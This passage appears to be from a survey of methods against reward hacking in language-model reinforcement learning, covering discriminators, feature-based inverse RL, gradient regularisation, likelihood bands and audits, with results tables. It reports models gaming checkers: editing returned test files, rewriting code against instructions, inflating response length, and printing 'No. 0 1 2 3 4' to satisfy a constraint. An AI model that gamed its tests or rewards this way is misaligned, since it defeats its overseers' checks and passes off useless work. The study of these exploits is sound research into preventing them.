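In a bug-fixing task, the demonstrations were 22,000 human repairs to short Python programs. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as people's. A model trained on the tests alone reached similar accuracy but often rewrote programs from scratch, although the prompt told it not to. Copying the demonstrations, or training on the discriminator's reward alone, produced small edits but hardly improved accuracy. The discriminator could recognise a small edit much more easily than a correct one.

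In a story-writing task, a language model compared each story with one written by a person, and its preference replaced the checker. A different language model judged the final results, and VARL's win rate against the human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the first model's preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. Damani and colleagues also tried several KL coefficients on this task. Even at 0.01, the stories were further from the human ones in genre, tone and other features than VARL's were, and the stronger penalty also held back the win rate.

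The evidence for multiplying the two rewards comes mainly from Countdown-Code. When the experimenters added them instead, a response could still earn the checker's full reward even when the discriminator identified it as an exploit, and the results were much worse. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

### What the discriminator can see

VARL's discriminator usually receives only part of a response. In the coding tasks, it receives the final code without the reasoning. In the story task, it receives another language model's short description of the plot, style and tone.

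Damani and colleagues tested this choice by giving the discriminator the full stories instead of the descriptions. It then relied heavily on length. The policy adjusted the length of its stories to match, the discriminator adapted, and story length swung widely during training. The judge's scores were also lower than with the descriptions. The extra information made the discriminator worse because length easily distinguished the two sources but had little to do with quality.

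Leaving information out of the discriminator's input can also hide an exploit. Two policies can match perfectly on the features the discriminator receives and differ in everything else, so it can't penalise an exploit that doesn't change those features. In Countdown-Code, the discriminator's input included the returned test file, where the exploit occurs. A designer who had not thought of that exploit might have given the discriminator only the solution file.

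### Demonstrations without a checker

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method that uses no checker and makes the features explicit. It describes each response by eight numbers: a language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the response's length, and the proportions of several topics. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, and the reward is ln D. A designer can see how much each feature contributes. The policy trains on this reward with a KL penalty, and the discriminator keeps retraining on the policy's recent responses.

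Despite the paper's title, language models wrote its demonstrations. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 responses for two audiences, adults and children. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each trained policy to the original 3-billion-parameter model, excluding ties. "Direct reward" means training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator.

| Training | From the original model | After cloning the demonstrations |
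|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 79.0% | – |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Here PARED added to cloning rather than replacing it. With only 500 demonstrations, it reached about 65% from either starting point, against 57.9% for cloning alone. On a second set of prompts and demonstrations, PARED scored 71.7% from the original model, while cloning scored 56.1%. With a different base model, PARED after cloning scored 61.8%, well below the 75.9% for direct reward. So learning how the features relate to the demonstrations is not always better than maximising the obvious features.

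It is also unclear how much of the gain came from matching. When PARED started from the original 3-billion-parameter model, the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations fell by 69%. When it started from the cloned model, which gave its highest win rate, the distance increased. The judge may have preferred something other than resemblance to the demonstrations, such as a particular style or length.

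Wiliński and colleagues found one exploit by reading the discriminator's weights. The first discriminator scored longer responses higher because length helped distinguish the demonstrations from the original model's responses. When they froze this discriminator and trained the cloned policy against it, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. By the end, the discriminator scored a demonstration above one of the policy's responses in only 7.6% of pairs, but the policy's win rate was just 58.1%.

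Retraining the discriminator during the run kept the average length near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate in the table. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% for a frozen discriminator and 84.6% for a retrained one. Retraining therefore matters most when the features include something the policy can exploit, and it doesn't require anyone to identify that feature in advance.

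Damani and colleagues say engineering effort reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability in their runs. A logistic regression on eight features is easier to keep stable than a neural network that reads whole programs, but it misses much more.

### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularisation needs no demonstrations during reinforcement learning. At each step it computes the gradient of the average reward, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference measures how quickly the gradient is changing, and the update uses it to move the parameters towards flatter regions. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

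The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K problems for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The rule-based reward checks the final answer and its format.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

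These figures measure correct answers directly, without relying on a language model as judge. The KL penalty helped with the exploitable judge, but made little difference or slightly hurt with the more reliable rule. Gradient regularisation did better in all four columns. With a learned reward model, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with gradient regularisation had a win rate of 59.2% against reference responses, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty.

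A related experiment suggests that the reference policy need not stay fixed. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced it with the current policy, so that the penalty no longer tied the learner to its starting point. In a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, i rounds of training with a penalty of strength λ lead to the same best policy as one round with a penalty of strength λ/i, but lowering λ alone did not match the result. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer training between resets, which lets the policy settle in flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate.

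The theory behind gradient regularisation does not cover broad, flat exploits. A checker that ignores part of every answer could create one, because many wrong answers would then earn the same full reward. When Moya and colleagues tested gradient regularisation in a simple one-step problem with a neural policy, exploits became more common during training. An accepted answer can be wrong even when the policy is in a flat region and close to the reference policy.

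### A band of likelihoods from the reference policy

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, change what the reference policy is used to evaluate. They study requests with an added constraint that a program can check. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its response. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfies the checker but does not answer the request.

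A KL penalty compares the policy with what the reference policy would write given both the request and the constraint, which may already be a poor answer. The CALIF method instead measures how probable the response is under the reference policy given the request alone. A string of five numbers is an unlikely answer to an ordinary question, so the exploit shows up as a low probability. Simply rewarding high probability also fails, because the policy learns to repeat predictable phrases.

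CALIF therefore sets a band for each prompt before training starts. The reference policy writes one response with the constraint and one without it. The average log-probability per token of each, given only the request, provides the lower and upper limits. During training:

- below the band, the response earns the checker's reward;
- inside the band, it earns the checker's reward plus 0.1, provided that it meets at least one constraint;
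- above the band, it earns nothing.

If the limits are in the wrong order, CALIF gives no bonus and keeps only the rule that a response gets no reward if its probability is higher than that of the unconstrained response.

Yoon and colleagues compared this with training on the checker alone, using a KL coefficient of 0.001 in both cases. The averages cover five model settings, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

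| Policy | Constraints satisfied | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Trained on the checker | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved response quality but lost more than half the gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of that lost gain was worthless, because a response can satisfy a constraint without answering the question. On prompts where the original model failed the checker and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checker alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. The comparison used only one KL coefficient, a weak one, so it doesn't show what a stronger penalty would have achieved.

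The band also uses the reference policy's unconstrained answer as a standard, so it would be a poor guide on requests that the reference policy answers badly. A response much better than the reference policy's may be less probable under that policy, in which case it loses the bonus.

### When the demonstrations contain the fault

All these methods can carry over flaws from their data or reference policy. A discriminator discourages an exploit only while the exploit is more common in the policy's responses than in the demonstrations. In the earlier calculation, if 60% of the demonstrations exploited the test, the discriminator would favour exploits until 60% of the policy's responses did too. VARL's success with 10% faulty demonstrations is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how large a share the method can tolerate.

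Moya and colleagues propose supplying the missing information by checking whether some accepted responses are actually correct. Their correction lowers the probability of the exploits found this way. Before applying this change, they remove the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, so that, to first order, any probability taken from exploits goes to correct answers.

The experimenters tested the correction on a digit-replacement task in which the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could exploit the checker by copying the hint. With ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, accuracy was 97.2% when the experimenters audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The theoretical guarantee requires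 audits that cover every exploit the policy might use. In this task, a program could easily supply the true answers for the audits.

Another option is to repair the checker, and which errors are repaired can matter more than how many. Li and colleagues started from a model with two kinds of error that the checker accepted, one wrong answer shared by all 64 problems and one specific to each problem. Removing either kind eliminated 64 errors, but at the higher learning rate, removing the shared answer left true accuracy 38 percentage points higher than removing the separate ones. The checker's reward stayed above 0.97 in both cases, so it did not reflect the difference.
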